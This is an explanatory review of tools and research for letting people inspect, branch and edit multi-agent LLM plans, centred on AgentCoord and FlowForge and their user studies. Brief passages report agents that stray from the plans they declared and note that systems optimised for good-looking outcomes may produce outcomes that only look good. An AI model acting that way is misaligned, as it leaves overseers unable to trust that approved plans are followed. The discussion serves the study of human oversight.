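# Human steering of LLM multi-agent workflows: branching, inspecting and editing a plan before it runs

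## What a coordination strategy is and when a person can change it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model with a role, a set of instructions and often some tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The agent takes an action, receives the result as text, and uses it to choose the next action. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. A coordination strategy is the full description of how the task is divided, which agent does each part, and how the agents interact. In many systems, another language model writes this strategy. A person who will rely on the result may want to read the strategy first and change it.

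The usual arguments for giving a task to several agents instead of one are that an agent with a narrow job does it better, that independent parts can run at the same time, and that one agent can check another. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the last argument in *AutoGen*, which presents a framework of that name for building multi-agent systems. They used the framework to compare one agent that both wrote code and judged its safety with a system that gave the two jobs to separate agents. On 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, the separate agents were better at identifying unsafe code. The gain in F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 8 percent with GPT-4 and 35 percent with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

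More recent comparisons are less favorable to teams. *PACE* (2026) pools 358 comparisons between a multi-agent system and a single pass by one model. The teams scored higher in 37 percent of them, but 0.032 lower on average. One study supplies half of those comparisons, and the deficit shrinks to 0.010 when every study counts equally, so the two may be roughly tied. Teams did better on financial retrieval, where the parts can run in parallel, and worse on software and planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes results from 260 configurations in which a team helped when the single agent was weak, and hurt once the single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks by itself. The agents worked without a person in every benchmark behind that figure, so it doesn't show how a team performs when somebody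 corrects its plan.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a model that would explain the mixed record. A single agent's work gets worse as its run gets longer, but every handoff between agents also does some harm. Splitting the task helps only past a certain length, and it never helps if a handoff does more harm than the long run. On this account, a planner can divide a task badly even when every step in the plan looks sensible.

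### A plan with four subtasks

Suppose a town council is thinking of opening its library on Sundays and asks a multi-agent system for a one-page recommendation. Three agents are available: a searcher, an analyst and a writer. The planner, the language model that writes the plan, breaks the request into four subtasks.

- **Visits:** the searcher finds out how many people use nearby libraries on Sundays.
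- **Costs:** the searcher finds out what Sunday staffing would cost.
- **Calculation:** the analyst works out the cost per visit.
- **Recommendation:** the writer turns the result into one page for the council.

In a plan graph, these are four boxes. Arrows run from Visits and Costs to Calculation, because the analyst needs both figures, and another runs from Calculation to Recommendation. No arrow joins Visits and Costs, so the two can run in either order or at the same time. The arrows never form a loop. *AIPOM* (Kim, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as breaking a goal into structured subtasks and assigning them to suitable agents. In its graphs, each box also lists the subtask's inputs and outputs, and an arrow links a particular output to a particular input.

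A council member reading this plan could object to how it is divided into steps. Some nearby libraries may belong to universities, and their Sunday attendance is of little use to the council, so the plan needs a step between Visits and Calculation to filter them out. The member could also object to which agent is assigned to a step. Wage rules are fiddly, so perhaps the analyst should look up the costs. Finally, the member could change the task process, meaning the ordered actions by which the agents on one subtask complete it. Suppose the writer and the analyst share the Recommendation. The writer might draft it, the analyst check the figures and the writer revise it, or each might draft a page and the writer merge them. The two procedures could easily produce different pages.

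The task process is also the easiest of these to overlook, because a graph with one agent per box cannot show it. AgentCoord, a visual design tool, shows it in a separate view.

### Planning before the run and deciding during it

The planner in the library example writes all four subtasks before the searcher opens any pages, but many systems plan as they go. In ReAct, the best-known alternative, an agent writes down a thought, takes an action and observes the result before choosing its next action. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, call planning in advance "decomposition-first" and the ReAct style "interleaved." They argue that planning in advance keeps the subtasks tied to the original request, but one error can make the whole run fail unless the system can revise the plan. Interleaving handles surprises better, though the agent may drift from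 its goal over a long run. For example, if no nearby library publishes Sunday figures, a ReAct agent can look for weekly ones, while a rigid plan would leave the analyst with an empty table.

Researchers have been moving toward interleaving planning with execution. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) connect this shift to open-ended environments, where a plan made at the start soon stops fitting. But they also report that on well-defined data tasks, making a full plan and revising it when needed was as accurate as planning step by step, and used a third to a half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). So planning first has benefits besides giving people a plan to read, at least when the work is predictable.

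Under interleaving, there is no sequence of steps for a person to check in advance. They can read the agents' instructions and any rules about which agent may follow which, but the actual division of labor is only settled during the run. A person can then read it only as an execution trace, the record of what the agents did and said. *Osprey* (2025), which describes an agent system for operating particle accelerators, argues for planning first partly because step-by-step agents offer few natural points for oversight before a costly or irreversible action. Osprey's planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

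Two things limit the value of such an approval, and the first is how little detail the plan contains. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) points out that the component that carries out a planned step may itself be a ReAct agent with a single objective, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this hybrid as a recommended pattern. The council member who approves Visits has therefore approved a goal, while the searcher has yet to choose which web pages to open and which to trust.

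The other limit is that agents may not follow the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans, then gave each plan to a generic ReAct agent as plain context. A rule-based checker counted a run as faithful if all the planned steps occurred in order, even with extra actions in between. Between 12 and 68 percent of runs passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. Runs with long plans passed least often. With DeepSeek-V4 on web-browsing tasks, 73 percent of runs with the shortest plans passed, compared with 6 percent of those with plans of more than ten steps.

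Oota and colleagues then built executors that force the agent to keep to the declared kind of plan. Success rose from 48 to 92 percent on a set of simulated household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on software repairs. Keeping to the plan may not explain the whole gain, because the kind of plan that did best on the household tasks tries several candidate plans and has a judge pick the best run, which would probably help anyway. But agents followed unenforced plans so poorly that a person's edit is only a suggestion if the software merely shows them the plan.

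### Before, during and after the run

*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts human feedback by when it arrives. Feedback before the run can set constraints and prevent serious mistakes, but it demands effort from the user before the system has produced anything. Feedback during the run lets the agents adapt, provided the system alerts the person in time and responds quickly. Feedback after the run interrupts nobody and can improve the next attempt, but it comes too late to help with the finished task.

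At each of these moments, a person can know and change different things. Before the library run, a careful reader can notice that the plan has no step for excluding universities, but can't foresee that the searcher will misread a table. Someone can notice that error during the run if they are watching and the interface shows intermediate results. Afterward, anyone who sees only the council's finished page has little reason to suspect the wrong number in it.

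That last situation is an example of supervising outcomes, which means judging work by its final result. Supervising the process means judging the steps that lead to that result. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the machine-learning research organization Ought, illustrates the contrast with examples from outside AI. Engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to go on, but they expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan with well-understood parts. Similarly, a reader trusts a literature review's answer only if the search and the selection of studies were sound.

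Ought gives two arguments for supervising process. First, for some tasks, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, outcomes arrive too late or never. Second, if developers optimize a system for outcomes that look good, it may end up producing outcomes that only look good. Ought also acknowledges evidence against this approach. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results performed much better than more structured ones and displaced them. Breaking work into steps that people can follow may therefore reduce its quality.

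Ought was writing about how to build and train AI systems. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to a person using a team of agents, and they built AMBIPOM, a plan-graph editor, on that basis. The library case suits the argument because the council can ask today whether the comparison towns are comparable, but won't learn for a year or more whether Sunday opening was wise. Reading a plan in advance is only part of supervising a process, because the plan describes the steps the agents are supposed to take, and the steps they actually took are recorded in the trace.

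### Code and free text in 2023

*AgentCoord* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that around 2023 people specified coordination strategies in either program code or natural language. AutoGen allowed both. A developer could write Python functions that determined when one agent consulted another, how many automatic replies to permit and when to stop. Such code is exact, and AutoGen made it shorter. Wu and colleagues used it to cut the core of one supply-chain assistant from more than 430 lines to 100. Even the shorter code is of little use to people who don't program.

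*AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system that produced a strategy in prose. A planner proposed a team, with a role description and a set of tools for each agent, and a second agent looked for missing or redundant roles. The planner also listed the steps, each with the agents responsible, the input and the expected output, and a third agent looked for gaps. After several rounds of drafting and review, the team began work under another agent that could adapt the plan during the run. When several agents shared a step, they spoke in a fixed order until they agreed or reached a limit on the number of rounds. Anybody could have read the plan before the run, but all the reviewers were language models. Pan and colleagues had to add a simple text editor for their own study so that people could change the plan.

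AutoGen's group chat, by contrast, set no order in advance. A manager, usually a language model, repeatedly selected the next speaker, collected that agent's response and sent it to everyone. AG2, a successor to the early AutoGen, documents the same arrangement. A user could have a planner agent draft a strategy in the chat, then inspect it and ask for revisions before the other agents began. But the manager still selected each speaker based on the conversation so far, so the draft was roughly equivalent to the unenforced plans that Oota and colleagues tested.

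Free text can also sound complete while leaving the main questions open. For example, the instruction "the writer and the analyst prepare the recommendation together" doesn't specify who drafts or whose view prevails if they disagree about a figure. Pan and colleagues raise the same questions about a line that has a chemist, a patent agent and a clinical scientist jointly drafting a patent application. The people they interviewed tended to discover such gaps from a disappointing run and then patch the text. After a few rounds, the description was long and messy, and one participant found that it sometimes contradicted itself.

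### Terms from study design

Finding out whether newer interfaces do better requires experiments with users. In a within-subject study, every participant tries every system, so each person's results can be compared across systems. This helps when there are few participants, because people differ a great deal in skill and patience. But practice or fatigue from one session carries over into the next, so researchers vary the order of the systems, which is called counterbalancing. Of the 13 participants in the study by He and colleagues, seven began with AMBIPOM and six with the alternative.

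That alternative is the baseline, the system researchers compare their own against, and what the comparison can establish depends on what the baseline lacks. The baseline in He and colleagues' study had an interface close to AMBIPOM's and lacked mainly the advanced ways of editing, so a difference in results can be attributed fairly directly to those. Pan and colleagues compared AgentCoord with two baselines, AutoAgents with the text editor and AutoGen's group chat, which both displayed their results in a plain text terminal. If participants prefer AgentCoord, the reason could be the structured strategy, the pictures, or not having to use a terminal.

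A Likert rating is a participant's answer on a fixed scale, commonly from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 or 7 for "strongly agree." He and colleagues report an average of 3.62 out of 7 for trust in LLM responses, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Such ratings record how a system felt to use, and a participant can feel in control of a plan that is getting worse. Participants can also often guess which system the researchers built, and some will rate it higher to be polite.

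## AgentCoord: branching a plan and choosing among alternative task processes

Before building AgentCoord, Pan and colleagues interviewed eight people about designing coordination strategies and heard three complaints. The first was that free text is ambiguous. The second was that there was too much of it. To learn which agents worked together or which step needed which result, people had to read long passages, first in the plan and then in the results in the terminal. The third was that they had no good way to explore alternatives. They could ask a chatbot for another version of a plan, but the chat was linear and didn't show the versions side by side.

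AgentCoord has a remedy for each complaint: a fixed structure for strategies, a set of linked pictures, and branches.

### The parts of a strategy

Pan and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on multi-agent collaboration and seven popular open-source frameworks to find a structure that would fit most systems. They identified six common concepts. A *plan outline* divides the goal into a sequence of *tasks*. Each task takes in *key objects*, which are named intermediate results such as a list of characters, and produces a new one. *Agents* complete a task by performing *actions*, the smallest observable units of agent behavior. Each action has an *instruction*, in ordinary language, on what to do and how.

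In the library plan, the key objects would be the Sunday attendance figures, the staffing cost, the cost per visit and the finished page. AgentCoord draws key objects and tasks as two sets of nodes. Green lines run to each task from the objects it needs, and an orange line runs from the task to the object it produces. A reader can therefore see what passes from Visits to Calculation. The outline is still a sequence, though, so Visits and Costs would appear one after the other, and the council member could tell that neither depends on the other only by noticing that no object connects them.

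AgentCoord goes into most detail at the level of the task process. Each action has four fields: the agent's name, the instruction, an interaction type and the "important input," meaning the earlier results that matter most for this action. There are four interaction types. To *propose* is to put forward something that may contribute to the task. To *critique* is to give feedback on another agent's result. To *improve* is to rework an earlier result, and to *finalize* is to deliver the task's output on the basis of the actions before it. If the writer and the analyst shared the council's Recommendation, the process might look like this:

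| | Agent | Type | Instruction | Important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writer | Propose | Draft a one-page recommendation | Cost per visit |
| 2 | Analyst | Critique | Check each figure in the draft | Cost per visit, action 1 |
| 3 | Writer | Improve | Correct the draft | Actions 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Writer | Finalize | Deliver the page | Action 3 |

If the writer and the analyst each wrote a page and the writer merged the two, the process would be two proposals and a finalize step. A reader can distinguish these procedures by their types alone, but not by the sentence "the writer and the analyst prepare the recommendation together", which describes both.

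Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent needs only its name and its instruction to act. They added the type and the important input to show how the action relates to the others. These labels are useful, but the same language model writes both the label and the instruction, and the two may not match. An action marked "critique" could have an instruction to tidy the wording, and a council member who skimmed the labels would then think someone was checking the figures. The instructions are also still free text, and putting them in a table doesn't make them more specific. "Check each figure", for example, doesn't specify what the analyst should check it against.

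### Drafting the strategy in three stages

Few people would want to fill in all these fields by hand, so a language model writes the first draft. The user supplies a goal *g*, any key objects that exist at the start (*I*), and a pool of candidate agents called the agent board (*AB*). Each agent has a profile describing its expertise. In the first stage, the prompt casts the model as a designer of outlines:

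*P* = LLM(*g*, *I*, prompt₁)

The result *P* is a list of tasks, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, each with a name, a description, its input objects and its output object. In the second stage, the model plays a manager. For each task *t*ᵢ, it works out which abilities the task calls for, reads the profiles and picks a team *A*ᵢ from the board:

*A*ᵢ = LLM(*g*, *t*ᵢ, *AB*, prompt₂)

Finally, the model plays a coordinator and writes the task process *S*ᵢ, an ordered list of actions for that team:

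*S*ᵢ = LLM(*g*, *t*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ, prompt₃)

Each formula lists the model's inputs. When the model picks a team for a task, its input includes the goal, that task and the whole agent board, but not the teams it has picked for other tasks. Nothing in the formula would prevent it from assigning the same analyst to look up the staffing costs and later check them. When the model writes a task process, its input likewise includes nothing about the processes of other tasks, and only the key objects connect one task to the next.

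This separation lets a user replace the team or the process for one task without disturbing the rest of the strategy. The drawback is that only the user looks at the strategy as a whole, at least once the outline is written.

The first formula also has no separate place for what the user already knows or prefers. A council member who wanted universities excluded would have to write that into the goal or fix the outline afterward. One participant in the study asked for a place to enter this information before the first draft.

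AgentCoord shows the finished draft in three views, one for each stage, and the results of a run in a fourth. Clicking a task shows its details in every view, moves its agents to the top of the agent board and lists what each agent is meant to do. The user can rewrite a task's description, change which objects it depends on or edit an instruction by hand. For larger changes, each of the first three views has its own space for exploring alternatives.

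### Branching the outline

Pan and colleagues explain the system using the example of writing a novel about the awakening of artificial intelligence. The first outline settles most of the novel's elements, including the main theme and the characters, before a task called "Plot Development". It ends with two tasks, "Writing Draft" and "Review and Editing". The imagined user considers these last two tasks routine and wants to merge them, and also wants to see other ways of developing the plot.

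The user first changes the ending by clicking the bottom of the Plot Development node to open a branch and typing "add a step to finalize." The language model then completes the branch. The new outline matches the old one through Plot Development, then has a single closing step.

The user next revises the beginning of the outline by clicking its starting point and typing "adjust steps before Plot Development, everything else same as baseline." To identify the baseline, the user selects the branch just made, which AgentCoord highlights in green, and then sets the number of new branches to three. The model returns three outlines that differ in the steps before Plot Development, and the user compares them and chooses the middle one.

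The two requests look similar on screen but protect the plan differently. A branch keeps everything before the point where it starts. That suited the first request, because the user wanted to keep the beginning and change the end. In the second, the user wanted to keep the end, so the branch had to start from the top. The model wrote a whole outline each time, and only a phrase in the request told it to copy the ending. A capable model will usually do that correctly with a handful of tasks, but the branch doesn't guarantee it, and Pan and colleagues did not measure how often the model changed something the user had told it to keep. With an outline of 20 tasks, a careful user would have to compare the endings line by line.

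Branching clearly adds a visible history. Earlier versions stay on screen beside later ones, and the user can return to any of them as the baseline for a new version. One participant called this organization of past attempts "extremely convenient," and another said it helped them focus on the exploration.

### Scoring the agents

Choosing a team works differently because the alternatives are agents on a board, and the user can combine them freely. In the novel-writing example, a Futurist and a Science Fiction Writer are assigned to select a theme. The user wants someone to add romance and someone with enough technical background to keep the story plausible.

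AgentCoord opens a heatmap of agents against abilities, in which the shade of each cell shows a score. The language model first selects three abilities as important for the task and scores every agent on each. Agents already on the team and agents outside it appear in separate groups, sorted by average score. The user can add abilities, and here adds "AI Tech Understanding" and "Love Element Understanding." The user then chooses to rank the agents by these two abilities, along with creative thinking and knowledge of AI ethics.

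The AI Scientist and AI Engineer agents both score 5 for technical understanding, but the Scientist does better overall on creative thinking and ethics, so the user adds it to the team. For romance, the model gives high scores to the Poet and the Cognitive Physiologist. Hovering over a score shows the model's reasons for it. After reading them, the user decides that a poetic understanding of love suits a novel better than a psychological one, and adds the Poet.

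This is a sensible way to divide the work, because the scores narrow a long list to a few names and the person then chooses on grounds that the scores didn't include. In the user study, Pan and colleagues created the agents by role prompting, which means telling a model to act as a particular expert. All the systems ran on GPT-4 by default, so the AI Scientist and the AI Engineer were probably the same model with different descriptions. Each score in the heatmap, such as a 5 for technical understanding, is therefore a language model's estimate for somebody with that job title. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the heatmap as a picture of the model's "prior knowledge," but they don't test whether an agent with higher scores does better work. One participant wanted to see an agent's past performance on its card, which would have been a firmer basis for choosing.

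### Branching a task process

The last task in the novel example is writing the story. Because the reader will see its output directly, the user decides to intervene in the individual actions. The user wants Isabella, the Science Fiction Writer, to lead the writing and the final draft to be vivid.

The user opens a branch at the start of the task process and types "Isabella takes the lead in writing novel while Carlos helps review." The model writes a new sequence of actions in which Isabella does most of the writing. The user finds that the revisions do too little to make the story vivid, so the user marks this process as the baseline and asks for three more branches in which every revision focuses on vividness. The model returns three processes that meet the requirement, and the user picks a favorite and continues to refine it.

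The user's first request was about who does what, and the model satisfied it. The second came after the user read the result and noticed something missing that they hadn't thought to ask for. This is a good reason to show people a draft instead of asking them for a full specification at the start. However, the example is invented and ends before the novel is written. The vividness requirement changed the agents' instructions, but an instruction to be vivid doesn't always produce vivid prose.

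### What the user has to compare by eye

AgentCoord ranks only the alternative agents. For outlines and task processes, it shows the branches side by side, colors each action by type and leaves the user to judge which branch is better. Pan and colleagues don't describe any way to estimate what a branch would cost to run or how long it would take, or to predict how good the result would be. *FLOWFORGE* (Hao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) later provided some of this by comparing candidate workflows by the computation they are estimated to need, by speed and by measures that the user defines.

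Users can compare alternatives by eye because AgentCoord splits the choice into stages. Suppose a user considers three outlines of four tasks each, with three possible teams for every task and three possible processes for every team. Each task could then be done in nine ways, each outline in 6,561 ways, and the three outlines together in 19,683 ways, which is too many to read. If the user settles the outline first, then the teams and then the processes, they read only three outlines, 12 teams and 12 processes. This shortcut can miss good combinations, because the user discards two outlines before seeing how agents would carry them out. It also depends on the three branches being really different. They all come from one model answering one request, and Pan and colleagues did not report how much such branches varied.

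A bigger problem is that the user chooses among plans without seeing what any of them produces. Someone who has planned many novels might predict which of three outlines will lead to the best novel, but most people would be guessing, and the interface doesn't help them correct a bad guess until after the run.

### The user study

Pan and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 23 to 28 from a local university, nine men and three women. All had a general interest in multi-agent systems and had used ChatGPT. Seven had heard of at least one LLM-based multi-agent system, and four had used one. None had taken part in the earlier interviews.

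Each participant used AgentCoord and two baselines (AutoAgents with a text editor, and AutoGen's group chat) in counterbalanced order. The researchers first demonstrated all three systems and let participants practice. For each system, participants then chose a goal, such as a tutorial on bubble sort (a simple sorting method) for children or a content strategy for a local event. They had to judge the first strategy, explore and improve at least three aspects of it, run it at least once, and improve something based on the results. They could then continue for as long as they liked. They could also use ChatGPT at any time with any of the systems.

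The participants then rated AgentCoord on a five-point scale and explained their ratings in an interview. The averages were high throughout.

| Statement about AgentCoord | Average |
|---|---|
| The structure is expressive and easy to understand | 4.75 |
| The structure makes designing easier | 4.75 |
| The generated strategy is a helpful start | 4.50 |
| The visual layout helps comprehension | 4.42 |
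| Exploring outlines is helpful | 4.50 |
| Exploring agent assignments is helpful | 4.75 |
| Exploring task processes is helpful | 4.09 |
| The results view helps with analysis | 4.17 |
| The system is easy to learn | 4.33 |
| The system is easy to use | 4.42 |
| I will use it again | 4.50 |

Pan and colleagues observed that participants generally explored outlines more than task processes, although the branching interface is nearly the same for both. One participant explained that at the outline stage they didn't yet know how to proceed and wanted to see possibilities. Because a task process is more detailed, they would "just want to directly modify" it.

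Branching is useful when people don't know what they want, but they often know by the time they reach the wording of one agent's instruction. Changing a few words is then faster than asking a model for three new versions and reading them all. The amount of text was also part of the problem. The colored highlighting was popular, but some participants still found too much text in the task process view, the only one that shows how the agents will work together, and wanted a summary of each instruction.

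The evidence for this preference is weak, however. Pan and colleagues report no counts of branches or edits, and the explanation comes from one person. The difference in ratings is also small. Twelve whole-number answers can't average 4.09, and the nearest possible averages are 4.08 and 4.17. Either would put the 12 people's combined rating only four or five points below that of the outline, which averaged 4.50.

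Participants liked the heatmap for assigning agents best. They called it insightful and engaging, but had no way of knowing whether its scores were right.

### AgentCoord against the two baselines

Participants also compared how well the three systems helped them understand a strategy, explore alternatives and analyze results, and how satisfied they were with the final result. AgentCoord did best on all four.

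Participants' comments suggest some reasons. In the AutoGen chat, the planner agent kept changing the strategy's format between revisions, which one participant found unsettling. AutoAgents kept a steady format, but participants found pages of plain text stressful to compare. AutoAgents also had no support for exploring alternatives, so participants copied text to ChatGPT and back and fixed the format by hand.

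With AutoGen, the agents often drifted from what the user expected and sometimes fell into an infinite loop. AutoAgents did not loop, which Pan and colleagues attribute to its step-by-step format. That format had no pictures or branches, so a person who only wants to prevent loops may not need a visual tool.

Another fault of AutoAgents, which AgentCoord shared, was that the results often left out things the strategy called for. For example, the agents would choose a story's main characters in one step, then leave them out of the finished story. Users couldn't catch this by reading the plan in advance, because the plan was fine. According to Pan and colleagues, AgentCoord's users could usually trace the cause in the results view and quickly adjust the relevant part of the strategy. Clicking a result there shows the part of the strategy behind it, and lines connect the result to earlier ones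 it may depend on. One participant liked to start from a task's final result and follow the lines backward to see how it was produced.

This is the study's most useful finding about oversight, and it applies after a run, when a structured plan helps people find what they need in a large amount of output. But the lines come from the "important input" field, which the model fills in before the run, so they show only what an action was supposed to use. If the writer ignored the character list it was supposed to use, the line would still appear, and the user would have to read both texts to find out. Pan and colleagues also don't report how many such faults occurred, how many the users noticed or how many of the repairs worked.

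### Problems with the comparison

The study measured participants' satisfaction, and nobody graded the outputs. The satisfaction ratings are hard to compare between systems because participants chose a goal for each one. Someone who made a bubble sort tutorial with AgentCoord and an event plan with AutoGen was rating two different products. Goals like these also have no right answer, so it isn't obvious what would count as being satisfied with a wrong output. The ratings would look the same whether overreliance, meaning accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, was common or rare.

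The instructions favored AgentCoord as well. Participants had to explore at least three aspects of every strategy, and AgentCoord was the only one of the three systems built for that. The ratings suggest that it makes required exploration more pleasant, but they don't show that people would explore unprompted, and a council member in a hurry might well accept the first outline.

The comparison was also slightly unequal because AgentCoord's users could switch to a faster model, Mixtral 8x7B, the first time they generated a strategy, while GPT-4 was the default everywhere else. Faster drafts may have made AgentCoord more enjoyable to use, but the smaller model may also have written worse ones.

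Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 was in early 2024, so the infinite loops and missing characters are probably a poor guide to how often agents fail now. The observations about people should be less dated, because reading three task processes takes about as long as it did then, and people probably still prefer to fix a sentence themselves when they know what it should say. However, the participants were young university people interested in the subject, so these observations may not hold for other users.

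A more demanding study would give everyone the same tasks, plant faults in the plans, and count how many people found them. Graders would also judge the results without knowing which system produced them.

### A fixed strategy, and later work

Pan and colleagues note that AgentCoord's strategy is static. Because it is planned in advance, a user can revise it between runs but not while the agents are working, as some later systems allow. In their example, an agent searching the literature finds a paper that interests the user, who would like one group of agents to read and discuss it and another to look into its authors. The user has to wait until the next run to add these tasks. Pan and colleagues also note that the agents exchange only text, so a writer agent couldn't pass a story to an illustrator agent and get pictures back.

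AgentCoord appeared in the journal *Computers & Graphics* in 2025. As of January 2026, the dblp page for its first author, *Bo Pan 0004*, listed no further work with AgentCoord in the title. Other groups have taken up the questions that the study left open. He et al. let users select part of a plan and request a rewrite of only that part, and tested whether such tools affected efficiency, effort and task success.

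## FlowForge: comparing candidate workflows by structure, cost and speed

AgentCoord's users have to read its branches to compare them. FlowForge draws each candidate as a small symbol showing its number of steps or model calls, so a user can compare a dozen designs before reading any in full. Hao and colleagues presented it in November 2025 at IEEE VIS, a visualization conference. They built it for AI researchers and developers, and they use "workflow" to mean roughly the same thing as "coordination strategy".

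### Design fixation

Before building FlowForge, Hao and colleagues interviewed four AI researchers who had each led at least one major multi-agent project. The team recruited them through personal contacts, and one was a co-author of the paper, so the sample was not independent.

The four described much the same habit of starting with a rough idea, building one workflow and getting it running. After that they mostly made small changes, such as rewording an agent's instructions, and looked for a different design only when something failed. Hao and colleagues call this design fixation, meaning early commitment to one solution when better ones may exist. The habit is understandable because each new design takes a lot of work to build and tune, but small changes can't fix a structural problem. If the library plan has the searcher look up visits and then costs, rewording its instructions won't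 make the two searches run at the same time.

The experts also said that practical matters such as cost often became clear only after they had built a workflow, when they no longer wanted to change much. Priorities differed between projects. One expert recalled a project in which latency, the wait for a result, determined every design decision.

All four experts rejected the idea of a planner that designs the whole workflow automatically, even though it would save all this effort. In their experience, an agent put in charge of the others often couldn't handle complex tasks, and human oversight remained critical. Within a workflow, they did sometimes let one agent choose which agent should act next, if the task called for adapting along the way. Models have improved a great deal since these interviews, though, and people who specialize in designing workflows may be inclined to value their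 own judgment.

### Three levels and a tree of alternatives

FlowForge divides the design into three levels. Task planning determines the subtasks and their order. Agent assignment determines whether one agent or several do each subtask, and how the several work together. Agent optimization specifies details of each agent, such as its persona, instructions, tools and data sources. Hao and colleagues based the levels on the interviews and on an analysis of 43 existing multi-agent systems.

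The user describes a task, and FlowForge prompts GPT-4o to write several plans that differ in the number of subtasks, in whether any run in parallel, and in focus. In one of the paper's examples, FlowForge proposed five plans for scripting a 25-second video to advertise a research paper. Some opened the video with an intriguing question and others with a surprising finding, while one involved extracting the research paper's main message and then inventing characters and a plot to convey it. The user can edit the text of a subtask, add or delete subtasks, and redraw the arrows between them.

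In FlowForge, the "Looks Good, Continue" button takes the current design to the next level, and the "Try Another One" button requests an alternative at the same level. FlowForge records the results in a tree, with the task plans at the top, the agent assignments for each plan below it, and the runnable versions below those. A user can take one plan straight to a running workflow or compare several plans before working out the details of any. The tree also makes fixation easy to spot, because a user who has tried only one idea will have a single long branch.

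### Four ways for agents to share a subtask

For subtasks with more than one agent, FlowForge offers four collaboration patterns. GPT-4o ranks them for each subtask, with an explanation. The user can switch to another pattern or change settings such as the number of agents.

In **reflection**, one agent writes a draft and another evaluates it, repeating until the draft meets a standard or they reach a set number of rounds. Designers often use reflection to improve accuracy, but the agents have to wait for each other. In **redundancy**, several agents with different perspectives respond to the same input at the same time. This can make the result more robust or creative without adding much delay, but the user pays for several answers and the workflow has to combine them. In **supervision**, a central agent chooses which workers should act on the input. This suits complicated tasks that need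 varied expertise, but the user can't know in advance which agent will do what. In **discussion**, agents converse, either in turns or all at once. Designers often use it to generate ideas for open-ended tasks, but several rounds can be slow.

To see the costs of a single subtask, suppose the council member is deciding how the agents should write the library recommendation and each agent calls the model once per turn.

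| Arrangement | Model calls | Calls that must wait in line |
|---|---|---|
| One writer | 1 | 1 |
| Reflection: writer and analyst, three rounds | 6 | 6 |
| Redundancy: three writers, then one agent to merge | 4 | 2 |
| Discussion: four agents speaking in turn for three rounds, then a summary | 13 | 13 |

Supervision is missing from the table because the number of calls depends on what the central agent decides during the run.

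FlowForge displays such sums on its boxes, for example "4*3 + 1 = 13 LLM Calls," and turns them into symbols called glyphs. At the task planning level, the glyph is a circle with one arc for each subtask. Stacked arcs mean parallel subtasks, and a larger circle means more steps in sequence. At the agent assignment level, the glyph is a row of bars. Each bar is one step, and its height is the number of agents the workflow calls at once. The three writers and the merging agent would appear as a tall bar followed by a short one, while reflection would be six short bars. A user could quickly see that reflection makes somewhat more calls and probably takes about three times as long. At the last level, the glyph is only a file icon because the structure no longer changes. Hao and colleagues tried adding more information to the glyphs but found that this made them too hard to read.

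### What a person can compare before the run

FlowForge also places the designs on a scatter plot, and the user chooses what each axis measures. The choices include the number of subtasks, agents or model calls, the running time, and measures the user adds, such as a rating for the output. Clusters show which kinds of design the user has explored, and gaps show which kinds they haven't. A design with no value for the chosen measure appears in a gray margin.

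Before a workflow runs, the user can see how many subtasks, agents and planned calls it has, but not its running time, token use or output quality. FlowForge gives a rough indication of some of these by marking the patterns along the axis. If the user selects latency, for example, redundancy appears at the low end, reflection in the middle and discussion near the top. The table above suggests that this order follows from how the patterns work. FlowForge also marks discussion and redundancy as more creative, which seems to be based on what designers usually use them for. Hao and colleagues report no test of whether these patterns are more creative.

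Whether a pattern improves the result depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on the same tasks, with the same tools and roughly equal computing budgets. Three of the teams resemble FlowForge's patterns: agents working independently, agents debating, and agents under an orchestrator. On financial analysis, these teams scored 57, 75 and 81 percent higher than the single agent, respectively. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, they scored 70, 42 and 50 percent lower. The independent team's results may understate the benefit of redundancy, because its final agent joined the answers together without comparing them. Even so, a fixed label on an axis doesn't show whether a pattern will help or hurt on the user's task.

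Counting model calls is also less reliable once agents have tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues give the maximum number of calls for a debate as *dnk* + 1, where *d* is the number of rounds, *n* the number of agents and *k* the number of steps an agent may take on each turn. For an agent that only writes, *k* is 1, and the formula becomes the kind of sum FlowForge uses. A search agent might open one page or 20 in a turn. FlowForge displays its count at the agent assignment level, before the user has chosen the agents' tools, so the true number is probably higher for agents with tools.

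Even a correct count of calls wouldn't be enough to work out the price, which depends on how many tokens each call uses. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software repair problems. A model's most expensive run on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same problem differed by a factor of 30. Input accounted for most of the cost, because an agent rereads its accumulated history at every step. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

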